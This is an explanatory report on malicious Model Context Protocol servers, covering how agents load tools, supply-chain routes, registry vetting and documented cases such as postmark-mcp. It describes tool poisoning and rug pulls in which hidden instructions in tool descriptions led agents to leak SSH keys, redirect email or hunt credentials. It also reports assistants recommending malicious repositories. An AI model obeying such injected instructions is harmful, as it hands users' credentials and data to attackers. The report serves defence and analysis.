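# Malicious MCP servers and whether registries, vetting and signing can stop them

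## How an AI agent gets its tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data. A language model on its own only produces text, so another program has to read a file, query a database or send an email for it. That program is called an MCP server, and the application that connects to it, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor, is called the client. MCP sets the format of the messages between them. People call the application an agent when it lets the model choose and use tools over many steps towards a goal.

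David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers built MCP in 2024, and the AI company Anthropic released it that November. Since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation. Anyone can write and publish a server, so a person who adds a tool to an agent is often running a stranger's code. Some of these servers have turned out to be malicious. The first widely reported case was the package postmark-mcp, exposed in September 2025.

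MCP has grown fast. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of its software development kits in the 30 days to November 23, 2026, up from more than 90 million in November 2025. Programmers use these kits (SDKs) to build clients and servers, and the count covers the Python, TypeScript, C#, Rust and Ruby versions. The figures are good evidence of roughly eightfold growth in a year, but poor evidence of how many people or servers are involved. A company whose build system reinstalls the same library a hundred times a day adds a hundred downloads a day, while a single remote server with a million users may add hardly any.

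### One tool call from start to finish

By the time a user asks an assistant about the weather in San Francisco, the client has sent the connected weather server a `tools/list` request and received its tool definitions. The weather example in the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* shows a definition with a name (`weather_current`), a display title, a plain-English description of what the tool does, and a schema that describes the tool's parameters (a location and a choice of units) in machine-readable form.

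The client gathers the tool definitions from all its connected servers and makes them available to the model. The model picks `weather_current` based on its description and sets the arguments to San Francisco and imperial units. The client sends these to the server in a `tools/call` request. The server runs its own code and returns a line of text giving the weather as 68 degrees and partly cloudy. The client adds that text to the conversation, and the model uses it to write its answer.

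A tool that reports the weather needs few privileges, but most useful tools need more. The server acts with whatever credentials the user has given it: the permissions of the user's account on the machine, a key for a paid search service in the configuration file, or an access token for a mailbox.

Whether a person approves each call depends on the client. The Model Context Protocol's tools specification calls tools "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them by itself. It recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that clients show the user the inputs before sending them. Both recommendations use the word "SHOULD", while the specification's binding rules use "MUST".

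To limit what a server learns, the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out the principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full history stays with the client. The protocol is weaker at controlling what servers send, because text from every server reaches the same model, and the model can pass on anything it has access to.

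### Local and remote servers

A local server runs on the user's machine and exchanges messages with the client through standard input and output, the basic text channels between programs. A remote server runs on its operator's machines and usually serves many clients, which reach it over the internet.

A local server's code sits on the user's disk, where a programmer can in principle read all of it, compare it with an earlier version or confine it to a container. The drawback is that, according to the Model Context Protocol setup guide, a local server runs with the permissions of the user's account and can perform any file operation the user could perform by hand. The guide's example server accepts a list of folders that it may open, but a malicious server could ignore such a list unless something outside the server enforced it.

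A remote server puts no code on the user's machine, so it cannot search the disk directly. However, the user can inspect only the tool definitions and results that the server returns, and the operator can change the server's code at any time. The definitions may also differ between users, because the specification lets a server vary its tool list with the caller's authorization. This allows a server to offer only reading tools to someone with read-only access, but a malicious server could also return fewer malicious tools to an outside inspector than to a victim.

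### The supply chain

*MCPGuard* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists official maintainers, company teams, open-source communities and individuals as sources of tools, and calls the result a loosely coupled "tool supply chain". An attacker can enter this chain by impersonating a known company and publishing a server that appears to be the company's.

Many developers keep their source code in a public repository, often on GitHub, where outsiders can propose changes through pull requests. An attacker can use a pull request to add a malicious server to someone else's project. In *Deadbugz*, Fogel (2026) described an active campaign of this kind in August 2026.

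The author builds a package from the repository and uploads it to a package registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Users of local servers generally install this package, which is not guaranteed to match the code in the repository. Anyone with publishing rights, including someone who has stolen the maintainer's access token, can publish a malicious update. An attacker can also compromise a dependency, which is another package that the server's package installs and uses. mcp.directory (2026) cites the compromises of the JavaScript packages axios and Mastra as examples of a danger that MCP users inherit. GitHub announced in June 2026 that npm would stop running packages' install scripts by default. This removes one way for malicious code to run, but a malicious dependency can still act once the server starts.

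Users find servers through catalogues. The official MCP Registry stores descriptions of servers and pointers to them but no code, while a directory such as Smithery may also host the servers it lists. An attacker who took over a hosting service could reach many servers and their users' keys at once. Wang and colleagues observed in October 2025 that marketplaces and hosting providers commonly lacked dedicated AI security teams, so they could not fully scan what developers submitted.

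Next, the user's client configuration names the servers to start or contact. An attacker who can edit it can replace a harmless command with a harmful one. *MCP Tool Poisoning*, an overview of such attacks, describes a flaw that Check Point Research disclosed. Once one team member had approved a configuration file in a shared project, the software trusted that file after every later change.

The chain ends with the running server. If it is remote, the configuration holds only an address, and an attacker who gains control of the domain can change where that address leads without touching the user's machine. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38* that MCP has no mandatory cryptographic server identity, so trust depends on the address or, for a local server, the file path. An encrypted web connection proves that the other end controls the domain, but an attacker who has taken over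 the domain can prove that too.

No single party is in charge of this whole route. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts known attacks into layers by who would have to stop them, from the model's provider to the registry, and maps existing defences onto the same layers. It finds that the defences cluster around the tools themselves and that the supply chain is one of the thinly covered parts.

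### What one configuration entry does

The setup guide's entry for its file-handling server, cut down to one folder, looks like this:

```json
"filesystem": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "@modelcontextprotocol/server-filesystem",
           "/Users/ana/Desktop"]
}
```

Claude Desktop runs this command each time it starts. `npx`, npm's tool for running packages, downloads the package first if the machine does not have it. The long name identifies the package, and the last item is the folder the server is allowed to open.

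The `-y` flag answers yes in advance to the prompt that `npx` normally shows before it installs anything. npm added that prompt partly because people mistype package names. Removing the flag would not restore the prompt here, because `npx` also skips it whenever its input does not come from a terminal, according to npm's manual, and a client that starts a server in the background connects that input to itself.

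The entry also lacks a version number. In a 2024 bug report, *[BUG] npx does not fetch latest possible semvar match* (jeff-an, 2024), an npm maintainer explained that a package name with no version gets the latest one. The maintainer added that `npx`'s private cache has to be able to update itself because users have no direct access to it. So an author can publish a new version one night, and the client may fetch and run it the next morning with no sign to the user that anything has changed.

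Chi, in *npx MCP server install is not installation*, goes further and describes this as downloading and executing arbitrary code "on every client start". That slightly overstates the problem, and Chi writes for Archestra, which sells a private registry as the remedy. `npx` will use a copy that already exists in the local project, and jeff-an had complained that some machines kept running an old version. The Python equivalent, `uvx`, takes the newest version on the first run and then reuses the stored copy until something clears or refreshes it, according to documentation from its maker, Astral. In all these cases, the user has not chosen a version. Users can choose one by writing an exact version number after the package name, which is called pinning.

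### Tool poisoning and rug pulls

Tool poisoning, one of two attacks that recur throughout the writing on MCP, means hiding instructions to the model in a tool definition. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) introduced the term with the example of a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description contained instructions to read the user's private SSH key, a file that can give access to other computers, and pass its contents along in an extra parameter named `sidenote`. The model was also instructed to distract the user with an explanation of arithmetic. Cursor's agent followed these instructions. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but the dialog did not show the full input, so the key was not visible.

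In a second experiment, the researchers also connected a trusted email server. They claimed in the adding tool's description that all emails had to go to a particular address for technical reasons, and the agent sent them there even when the user had named another recipient. The agent does not have to call the malicious tool for this attack to work. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) likewise explains that the model receives tool definitions when the client lists the tools, before there is any call for a user to approve. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, attributes the problem to the models, which "will trust anything that can send them convincing sounding tokens". Invariant Labs ran its demonstrations on April 2025 software and published no success rate, so they show that the attack can work, but not how often it would work on a current model.

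A rug pull means turning a server malicious after users have come to trust it. The server's author can release a new version of the package or have the running server return different tool definitions, which requires no new version. The specification allows a tool list to change over time and only recommends that the server notify clients that have subscribed to such changes, so a malicious server can omit the notice. The security researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani, quoted by the technology writer Mello, says the user's approval then refers to "a definition that no longer exists". The server in Fogel's report offered text formatting and summaries until a client had made three calls, then returned instructions to look for SSH keys and cloud credentials. The current specification forbids servers from varying their tool list as a side effect of earlier requests, but a malicious author can ignore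 that rule.

### How MCP servers differ from ordinary packages

Much of this risk predates MCP. Local MCP servers come from the same registries as other software and are vulnerable to the same stolen tokens, lookalike names and compromised dependencies. Chi lists npm incidents going back to 2018 and argues that MCP makes such attacks worse because servers hold credentials and act on accounts, whereas earlier attacks could reach only a build system. This understates the earlier attacks, since an ordinary malicious package on a developer's laptop can read the same files as a local MCP server.

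The firmer difference from an ordinary package is that the model reads an MCP tool's description and decides from it what to do next. With an ordinary package, a programmer reads the documentation and then decides what to write. A sentence of English in an MCP description can therefore do harm that would otherwise take code. Wang and colleagues conclude that the attack surface has moved from running code to interpreting language. "Widened" might be more accurate than "moved", because a local server with malicious code can do harm without deceiving the model.

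Agents also use tools differently from the way developers use libraries. A developer typically adds a library once and calls it from code that stays the same until someone edits it. An agent may call a tool hundreds of times a day, and the model writes new arguments each time from the emails, files or customer records involved in the task. The setup guide describes a user who reviews every request, but people who run agents overnight or on a schedule do so to avoid having to be present. A server that starts copying their data during such a run can continue until someone checks.

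## Malicious servers that have been found

The npm package postmark-mcp copied its users' email to an outside address. Postmark is a commercial email delivery service, and its owner, ActiveCampaign, maintains an MCP server for it in a public GitHub repository. In September 2025 an outsider published that code on npm under the same name. The copy worked like the original, so an agent could use it to send email, fill in templates and track campaigns. Version 1.0.16 then added one line of code that put the outside address in the blind-copy (BCC) field of every email the server sent.

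An automated scanner at the security company Koi flagged the new version, and Koi's researchers found the line. Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025) dates Koi's report to September 25 and notes that the attack was simple, with no disguised code and no search of the machine for passwords or keys.

The model supplied the recipient, subject and text. The server's code added the extra address after the model made its call, so a user who checked every call before approving it would have seen nothing wrong. The server passed the message to Postmark for delivery, so the copy went out as ordinary mail from the user's own account.

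Koi's claim that users had given up control of their "entire email flow" is overstated, because the server handled only the emails that an agent sent through it. A shop that uses Postmark for receipts and password resets would normally send them directly from its website, so those emails would not pass through the package.

Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. This left the name free, since npm gives a plain package name to whoever publishes under it first. Postmark told users to remove the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

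Koi asked the developer for an explanation. The developer did not answer, but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but npm cannot remove software from users' disks, and clients keep starting the copy they already have. Affected users had to find out about the problem and remove the package themselves.

### How much email it copied

Koi estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but called the figure a "guestimate". It assumed that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a different organisation, and that each of these 300 organisations had 10 to 50 emails stolen a day.

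The 1,500 downloads are the only measured input to the estimate, and downloads are as poor a measure of users here as they are for MCP's development kits. npm's counts include downloads by mirrors and security scanners, which fetch new releases automatically. Some of the downloads must also have been of the earlier, harmless versions. The other inputs are guesses, and the result is proportional to each of them. If 2% of downloads led to active use, the same calculation would give 300 to 1,500 emails a day.

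Koi gave no count of emails that reached the outside address. It also described all 1,500 weekly downloads as still compromised after the deletion, which contradicts its assumption that four in five were not in use. The estimate shows only that the theft could have been large.

### When it happened, and who did it

Koi warned that a tool can be "completely legitimate for months" before it becomes malicious, and described a hypothetical victim discovering that an assistant had been copying emails for months. Techzine's *Malware in MCP server reveals fundamental security problem* presented the hypothetical as fact, reporting that the backdoor had forwarded email for months.

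The known dates rule that out. According to The Hacker News, the developer first uploaded the package on September 15, 2025 and released version 1.0.16 on September 17. *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), from Thailand's response team ThaiCERT, gives the same dates, though they may come from earlier coverage. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, lists 1.0.16 as the first malicious version but gives no upload date. OSV published the entry on September 26.

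The download figures also support this. The Hacker News counted 1,643 downloads over the package's whole life, about eight days' worth at 1,500 a week. Three months at that rate would have produced nearly 20,000.

The malicious version had been available for about eight days when Koi published its report. The earlier, harmless versions were all released within a two-day period, which was hardly long enough to earn users' trust. Users more probably trusted the Postmark name, so although the case has the form of a rug pull, it relied mainly on impersonation.

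The security firm NopalCyber instead wrote in its advisory that the publisher's account "was compromised". Koi, Postmark and OSV mention no hijacking. Koi thought the domain receiving the emails was another of the developer's side projects, and The Stack described it as the developer's own website. A hijacker would have needed control of that domain as well as the npm account. The evidence is against a hijacking, but nobody can rule it out because the developer has given no public explanation.

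Koi sells a gateway that blocks suspicious packages, and its report ends by recommending the product. This commercial interest is a reason to discount its broader claims, such as that no traditional security tool would have flagged the change. However, OSV's entry, which came from Google's open-source security team, describes the same behaviour, so Koi is not the only source for the backdoor.

### Other packages on npm and PyPI

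The number of other malicious servers is hard to estimate, because a careless author and a hostile one can produce similar code. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025) describes an automated audit that flagged nearly 8% of the servers, or about 1,400, as possibly malicious. VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, cautioned that developers can publish critical vulnerabilities without meaning any harm. Unintended vulnerabilities, like the flaw that researchers found in the directory Smithery, are a different problem from servers built to steal. Far fewer servers have been confirmed as malicious, because confirmation requires someone to read the code or watch it run.

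In autumn 2025 Koi found a second malicious server on npm, `@lanyer640/mcp-runcommand-server`, with hundreds of installations. It correctly performed its stated function, letting an agent run commands on the user's machine. It also opened two reverse shells, connections from the victim's machine that let an attacker type commands on it. One opened during installation, before any agent had used the server. According to Fogel, this package too started out clean and became malicious through an update.

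JFrog's *3 Malicious MCP servers found on PyPI* traced the same campaign to Python's package registry, where three more servers connected to the same internet address. One server's documentation stated, in Chinese, that it would connect to a specified address when it started. JFrog suspects that the author disclosed this to make the connection look innocent. A remote administration tool might legitimately connect to an address the user chooses, but in this campaign the user had no choice. OSV's *MAL-2025-191647* (2025) records that the author had fixed the address in the code of one of the three servers.

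Another npm package was a near-perfect copy of the MCP server for WaterCrawl, a web-crawling tool. Koi found that it contained GlassWorm, a strain of malware Koi had been tracking for almost half a year. The publisher released five versions in a single day, all malicious. The main file began with 26 lines of normal set-up code, followed by a decoder for instructions written in invisible Unicode characters. The package also included a ready-made configuration to paste into an AI coding tool.

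### Fake servers on GitHub

A registry can at least scan the packages it stores, but other attackers have avoided registries and put their servers directly on GitHub. In late November 2026 the application-security firm Apiiro reported on an operation it calls MIOU, which included two servers posing as helpers for the crypto exchanges Lighter and Aster. Traders on these exchanges earn points towards token giveaways, and the servers offered to check a wallet's trading volume, points and eligibility. The victim had to find one of these servers, copy it from GitHub and add it to a client such as Claude, Cursor or Cline (The Hacker News, *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users*, 2026).

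A client starts a local server by running its program, and only then asks it for a list of tools. The fake servers launched a hidden background task as soon as the program ran. In Apiiro's test on an isolated Windows machine, the server fetched encrypted malware about 18 seconds after starting. The agent had not yet called a tool, so there was no call for the user to approve. Approval prompts for tool calls can limit what an agent does with a server, but they appear too late to stop the server's own code from running.

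That code installed two programs. One, called Beretta, steals data from about 200 browsers, crypto wallets and other applications, according to ThreatRoundup's *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Rob You* (2026), a summary of Apiiro's findings. The other monitors the clipboard, and when the user copies a crypto address to pay someone, it replaces that address with one of 23 belonging to the attackers.

Those addresses had received about $49,900 since February, at November 16 prices. Apiiro excluded transfers between the attackers' own wallets, but it published no victim count, and some of the money may not have been stolen. The share that came through MCP servers is unknown and may be small. MIOU had 36 live repositories at the time of the report, and ThreatRoundup lists the others as trading bots, wallet tools and apps that display fake balances.

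The operators worked hard to make their repositories look popular. Apiiro ran 54 searches of the kind a developer might make on GitHub, and a MIOU repository came first in 18 of them. Of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on the repositories, 1,222 looked as if someone had created them in batches. A bot had made 26,407 of the 26,511 recorded code changes, so the projects appeared busy. GitHub had removed 17 repositories by November 26, and the operators were still adding new ones two days later.

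SmartLoader, an older criminal operation that used to target people looking for pirated software, had already turned to MCP. Straiker's *SmartLoader Clones Oura Ring MCP to Deploy Supply Chain Attack* (2026) describes how the group copied a genuine server for the Oura Ring, a wearable health tracker, and got the copy listed in the directory MCP Market. The download contained an extra file that installed StealC, a program that steals saved passwords, login sessions and crypto wallets. Straiker also mapped a network of supposedly fake GitHub accounts behind the copy. The evidence that these accounts are fake is weaker, because it relies on signs such as recent creation dates and similar activity, which real users who copied the project around the same time could share.

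By July 2026 the same malware was spreading on a much larger scale. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counted about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories in an operation called FakeGit. More than 800 of them posed as MCP servers or as Skills, which are packaged instructions for agents, and Island found over 600 listings for such repositories in public catalogues. At least some of the repositories posing as MCP servers contained no MCP server. One advertised 263 tools for the data platform Databricks, but its download held a launcher, a program for running scripts, and malware disguised as a text file, so an agent would have had nothing to connect to.

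Island also reports more than 14 million downloads from about 200 repositories across the whole operation. The three most-downloaded examples it names are an HTML parser, a résumé parser and an image generator, so the total is a poor measure of how many people installed a fake MCP server.

AI assistants sometimes helped spread the malicious repositories. Gemini listed one first when Island, which sells a browser for businesses, asked it for a free Walmart MCP server, and ChatGPT picked the same one as the best place to start. Claude Code recommended a harmless Skill when Island asked for one, but in one run it also repeated a malicious repository's installation instructions. In other runs it noticed the suspicious contents and refused. Island didn't publish a failure rate, so the tests show only that an assistant can pass on such a link.

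### Attacks that work through the model

Manipulating the model was central to two further attacks. One was SANDWORM_MODE, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) carried in 19 npm packages with names resembling those of popular developer tools. SecurityWeek reports that it used stolen npm and GitHub credentials to spread to other projects. The security firm Socket said it strongly resembled Shai-Hulud, a campaign that hit roughly 800 npm packages in September and November 2025.

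On an infected machine, SANDWORM_MODE installed a rogue MCP server for Claude Code, Cursor, Continue and Windsurf without the user's knowledge. The server used prompt injection, text that a model mistakes for instructions, to steal data. The worm could have read many of the same files directly, but the attackers may have preferred to use a coding assistant because it reads files all day and one more read attracts little notice. npm no longer carries any of the 19 packages.

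The other case is the server that Fogel observed changing its tool definitions after three calls. Invariant Labs had demonstrated much the same method in a laboratory experiment in April 2025, in which a harmless-looking tool later changed its description and got an agent to send a user's WhatsApp history to an attacker. Sixteen months later, somebody tried to put such a server into other people's projects.

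The attempt seems to have failed. One GitHub account submitted 23 pull requests in 74 minutes on August 10, 2026, and 17 of them added the remote server to a project's configuration. When Fogel reviewed the 23 requests, the maintainers had merged none, closed 19 and left four open. Fogel confirmed that the server returned the malicious instructions but did not report any agent that had followed them. The motive is unclear because the account had also published the server's source code, which would be unusual for someone planning a theft.

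### Old methods under a new label

Apart from these two cases, the attackers had little need to deceive a model once the victim had installed the software. They got victims to install it by borrowing a name or faking popularity, then relied on ordinary code that would have worked as well in other software, such as a PDF reader. A scanner that looked only for hidden instructions in tool definitions would have missed postmark-mcp, the reverse shells and MIOU.

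The list of known cases may still overrepresent malicious packages and repositories. Security firms have scanned these for malware for years, and the code doesn't change while they inspect it. A remote server can change what it returns, so an inspector who made fewer than three calls to Fogel's server would have seen only harmless definitions.

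## What the official registry and the directories check

The official MCP Registry checks who published a listing, but not what the listed server does. It mainly serves other directories. According to Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, these directories should copy its records regularly, perhaps once an hour, and clients should get listings from them. A bad entry can therefore reach users through a directory they know better than the registry.

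### Publishing a server, step by step

Suppose a developer called Alice has written a weather server and uploaded it to npm as `weather-mcp`. To list it, she writes a file called `server.json`, which in a cut-down form might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "io.github.alice/weather-server",
  "description": "Weather forecasts for any city",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "packages": [{
    "registryType": "npm",
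    "identifier": "weather-mcp",
    "version": "1.2.0"
  }]
}
```

The `packages` part of a server's record lists where a client can find the code. The record for a remote server gives a web address instead. Either way, the server must be open to the public, so a company that wants to list private servers has to run its own registry.

Alice then must prove her identity. If she logs in through GitHub, she may publish under names that begin with `io.github.alice/`, which is her namespace. To use an organisation's namespace, she must be one of its owners on GitHub. Ordinary membership used to be enough. The Model Context Protocol authentication guide explains that the stricter rule stops ordinary members from overwriting the organisation's entries.

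A company can instead prove that it controls a domain. It creates a pair of cryptographic keys and puts the public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website. The publishing tool signs a timestamp with the private key, and the registry checks the signature against the public key. The owner of example.com can then use names that begin with `com.example`, the domain written backwards.

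The registry next checks that Alice controls the package she is listing, since she could otherwise claim someone else's. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* gives a method for each kind of package. An npm package must contain an `mcpName` line that matches the name in `server.json`. For PyPI, the registry looks for the name in the README, and for a container image (a server packaged with everything it needs to run), it looks for a label. In principle, only someone who can publish the package can add these markers.

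Until version 1.7.9, the registry's software skipped the ownership check on a container image whenever the service storing the image rejected requests because it had received too many. OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026) explains that a publisher could then list an image that belonged to someone else. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) adds that the image's label was the only proof of ownership the registry required. OSV rates the severity as low, which seems right, because the flaw let an attacker point to another person's image but not alter it.

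Once the checks pass, the registry stores the record. Nobody can edit the record of a published version, and authors cannot withdraw it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*. To change anything, Alice has to publish a new version.

The software that a fixed record points to can still change. The operator of a remote server can change the code running at the listed address. A container image's record can use a tag such as `1.0.0`, which the publisher may later be able to move to a different image. Records for MCPB files, which package ready-to-run servers, must include a fingerprint of the file, but the registry leaves it to clients to check that the fingerprint matches.

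The registry never inspects the code. The markers in the package are only text, and according to the authentication guide, the registry "never reads or writes your code". The registry's publication checks do not cover tool definitions either, so a poisoned description can pass as easily as a malicious program.

### What the maintainers remove

Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and non-working servers after publication. They do not remove servers for being buggy, having security vulnerabilities or duplicating others. The policy tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation" because the project has little capacity for it. Model Context Protocol's April 2026 charter for the working group lists two leads, two other current members and a half-hour weekly meeting.

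Anyone who finds a malicious server should report it to the package registry that holds the code and open an issue on GitHub. When the maintainers remove an entry, they mark it as deleted but usually leave the record readable. Each directory's operator decides whether to remove its copy. The process includes no warning to people who have already installed the server.

The policy is unclear about impersonation. The Model Context Protocol launch announcement of September 2025 listed impersonation, spam and malicious code as violations that users could report. But the policy's list of what maintainers remove omits impersonation, so an impostor server that works and does no visible harm might be allowed to stay.

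### The case for a thin catalogue

The maintainers chose this design deliberately. In 2025, client developers were collecting servers by scraping GitHub or copying other people's lists, so the maintainers first aimed to make servers easy to find. In *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry*, Gooding (2025) quotes the maintainer Tadas Antanavicius, co-creator of the directory PulseMCP, on the decision to leave source code concerns to the package registries. Antanavicius put off code scanning and defences against tool poisoning until after the first version.

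There is a reasonable case for this. npm and PyPI already hold the code and scan it, so another scan would repeat much of their work. Users also differ in which servers they want listed. A hobbyist may want every server, while a bank may want a few dozen that its own staff have examined, and both can build their lists from the same records. Toby Padilla, a maintainer from GitHub, compared the plan to MusicBrainz, a community music database that companies build on.

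However, the approach depends on someone else doing the checking, and those checks don't always cover everything a registry entry links to. OX Security's *Shai-Hulud Outbreak Debrief* (2026) describes an August 2026 case involving an official registry entry for V.A.P.E, a server for cryptocurrency security. The package on PyPI was clean, but the entry also linked to the server's GitHub repository, which held settings files that started the Shai-Hulud worm when a developer opened the project in Claude Code or VS Code. PyPI's scanners would not have caught this because they check what people upload to PyPI, not every repository that an MCP listing mentions.

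The official registry supplied only a link, and someone who installed just the package would not have opened the infected files, so OX, which sells security software, overstates the registry's role when it says the worm arrived directly through it. The same outbreak is better evidence against relying on package registries. GitHub announced malware scanning of new npm packages on July 28, and within days the worm had compromised more than 440 of them, two of which stayed available for three days.

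Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, object that a listing looks like approval. When they wrote, Slack had no official MCP server, but PyPI carried two unofficial packages named `slack-mcp-server` and `slack-mcp-server-v2`. Users could not tell from the installation command that Slack had not made them. Listing such a package in the official registry could make it look safer, although the registry requires no code review or malware scan.

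They did not measure how users interpret a listing, and all three work for companies that sell security or MCP products. Still, the project's own language supports their point. Its charter describes users installing servers "with confidence", but under its moderation policy users should expect almost no moderation. Gooding also quotes Mahesh Murag of Anthropic describing an agent that would search the registry, "find an official server, install it, and run the task". A warning in the documentation would not help much in that case, since the user might never see it.

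A directory could stay open and still address much of this objection by showing, next to each server, which checks it has passed and whether anyone has examined the code.

### Still a preview

The registry launched as a preview on September 8, 2025, and its documentation still carried the preview notice in late November 2026. According to the notice, the project may reset the registry's data, so even uneditable records could be lost. In the April charter, a stable first version of the registry's API was still at the "Ideating" stage, with no target date.

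*The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) set five priorities in August: messaging for agents, connections over the web, agent identity and security, the protocol's basic features, and better development kits. The registry is not one of them. The roadmap mainly concerns the protocol's specification, and the registry has its own working group, so the registry's absence does not mean work on it has stopped. But the working group's list of planned work does not include code scanning.

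### Would these checks have stopped postmark-mcp?

The official registry probably would not have stopped postmark-mcp, although this is an inference from the registry's rules and not a reported event. The registry opened a week before the impostor uploaded the package to npm, so the impostor could have tried to list it there.

The impostor could not have used a name based on Postmark's domain without access to its DNS records or website, and could not have used one based on Postmark's GitHub organisation either. But the impostor could have logged in with a personal GitHub account, added the `mcpName` line to the npm package and listed it as something like `io.github.someone/postmark-mcp`. The ownership checks would have passed, because the impostor controlled both the account and the package.

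The first versions were harmless, so a moderator looking for malware would have found none. Listing the malicious version 1.0.16 would have required only the same proof of ownership.

A careful user might have noticed the personal account in the server's name, but that is a weak warning because many honest developers publish under their own names. It would have been more useful if Postmark had also listed a server under its own domain, so that the user could compare the two. People who installed the package directly from npm would never have encountered the check.

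### Smithery's scans and its hosting flaw

Some directories check more than the official registry does. Smithery and Invariant Labs announced a scanning partnership on April 24, 2025, according to pratikdhanave's developer blog post *Registry-level MCP security*. Invariant's scanner, MCP-Scan, would check every server listed on Smithery and show the result on the server's page. It would also rescan servers, so it could catch tool definitions that changed after publication.

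The scanner looks for hidden instructions, suspicious references to other servers and known forms of prompt injection. These checks help against tool poisoning, but not against malicious code like postmark-mcp's. The blog post also recommends that authors run MCP-Scan before publishing, because a server that passes on their machine will pass on Smithery. An attacker can do the same and rewrite a malicious description until it passes.

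Smithery also hosts many of the servers it lists, so a flaw in its systems can expose the users of a legitimate server. To have a server hosted, an author gave Smithery a GitHub repository containing the code and a configuration file, and Smithery's machines built the server from them. In June 2025, researchers at the security company GitGuardian found that the setting for the build folder accepted locations outside the author's repository.

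The researchers set it to `..`, which means "the folder above this one". On Smithery's machine, that was the home folder of the account that ran the builds, and it contained an access token for Fly.io, the cloud service that ran Smithery's servers. The build needed the token only to reach stored server images, but the token also gave control over 3,243 applications, most of them hosted MCP servers. The researchers used it to run commands on a hosted server and record its incoming traffic, which included a client's key for the Brave search service. An attacker could have collected keys from other servers in the same way.

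GitGuardian discovered the flaw on June 10 and reported it on June 13. Smithery replaced the token and partially fixed the flaw the next day, then completed the fix on June 15. GitGuardian published its account in October and said there was no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw. *Smithery.ai fixes path traversal flaw that exposed 3,000 MCP servers* (French, 2025) repeats that claim, but neither account explains how anyone looked for evidence.

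### GitHub's short list

GitHub runs a much smaller, curated registry. In April 2026, OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reported that 9 of 11 MCP registries had accepted a malicious test server. OX Security says in another summary that only GitHub's registry blocked it, so the result for one of the 11 is unclear. The test shows that malicious servers could get into most of these registries, but one test server can't show how often their checks fail.

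OX advised users to install servers only from verified sources such as GitHub's registry, but this limits their choice. The security company UpGuard refers to a "57-server official registry", probably GitHub's, and argues that developers search Smithery or MCP.so first because those sites list the tools they need. UpGuard also reports 3 to 15 lookalikes for each brand on MCP.so, which it describes as unmoderated.

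*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) collected about 45,000 entries from Baidu's MCP World and roughly 30,000 from MCP Market, the directory that had listed SmartLoader's fake Oura server. Many entries may be duplicates or of little use, but a list of 57 will still lack many tools that people need.

### Listings whose servers have disappeared

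A listing that was safe when published can become dangerous if its owner abandons it. OX found 5,095 distinct hostnames, the internet names of the machines behind remote servers, in 15,465 listings from five registries. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an October article by OX's Moshe Siman Tov Bustan, reports that 2.3% of the hostnames, or about 117, no longer led to a server. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

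A buyer would receive requests from any agent that still had the old address in its configuration. The buyer might also be able to publish new versions under the domain's name in the official registry, because the registry checks only who controls the domain now. Six is a small number, and OX doesn't say whether any agents were still calling those addresses, but the attack would be cheap.

OX's other figures are less alarming. 15.6% of the hostnames led to machines outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. This matters to companies that must keep their data in a particular country, but it is not evidence of malice. Another 0.45%, about 23 hostnames, used consumer tunnelling services, which can make a server on someone's home computer reachable from the internet.

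The article also claims that OX found "no guardrails and no review" in the most popular marketplaces. OX's April test contradicts this if GitHub's registry is one of those marketplaces, and *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn* (Muncaster, 2026) names that registry as a source for the new study. OX has a commercial reason to make the catalogues sound unregulated, but the expired domains are a real problem.

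### Installations that bypass every catalogue

A client can start a server from an entry in its configuration, without consulting any catalogue. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset of MCP projects, draws on configuration files that record which servers a project's developers chose and how to launch them. Coding agents also contribute to these projects. Someone who joins a project may therefore start using a server that a colleague or an agent chose months earlier.

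Servers can also come with other add-ons. OpenAI's coding agent Codex automatically installs the MCP servers that a Skill lists as requirements, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of 11 coding agents. Codex can ask the user first, but this is optional. The user may have examined the Skill without looking at the servers it requires.

A coding agent might install an abandoned server because the name appeared in its training data. The evidence for this is indirect and comes from other kinds of software. Microsoft's *Why AI coding agents keep using deprecated CLIs and SDKs* (2026) explains that an old tool may have ten years of tutorials and its replacement only six months, so the model keeps choosing the old one.

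*YUL* (2026) tested how often two coding agents chose outdated versions of the software their projects relied on. The agents wrote version numbers for GitHub Actions (ready-made steps for automating work on GitHub) from memory. All 30 runs of each agent produced an outdated version, such as version 4 of a common action whose latest release was 7.0.1. The agents did much better with npm and PyPI packages, where they mostly used commands that look up the latest release.

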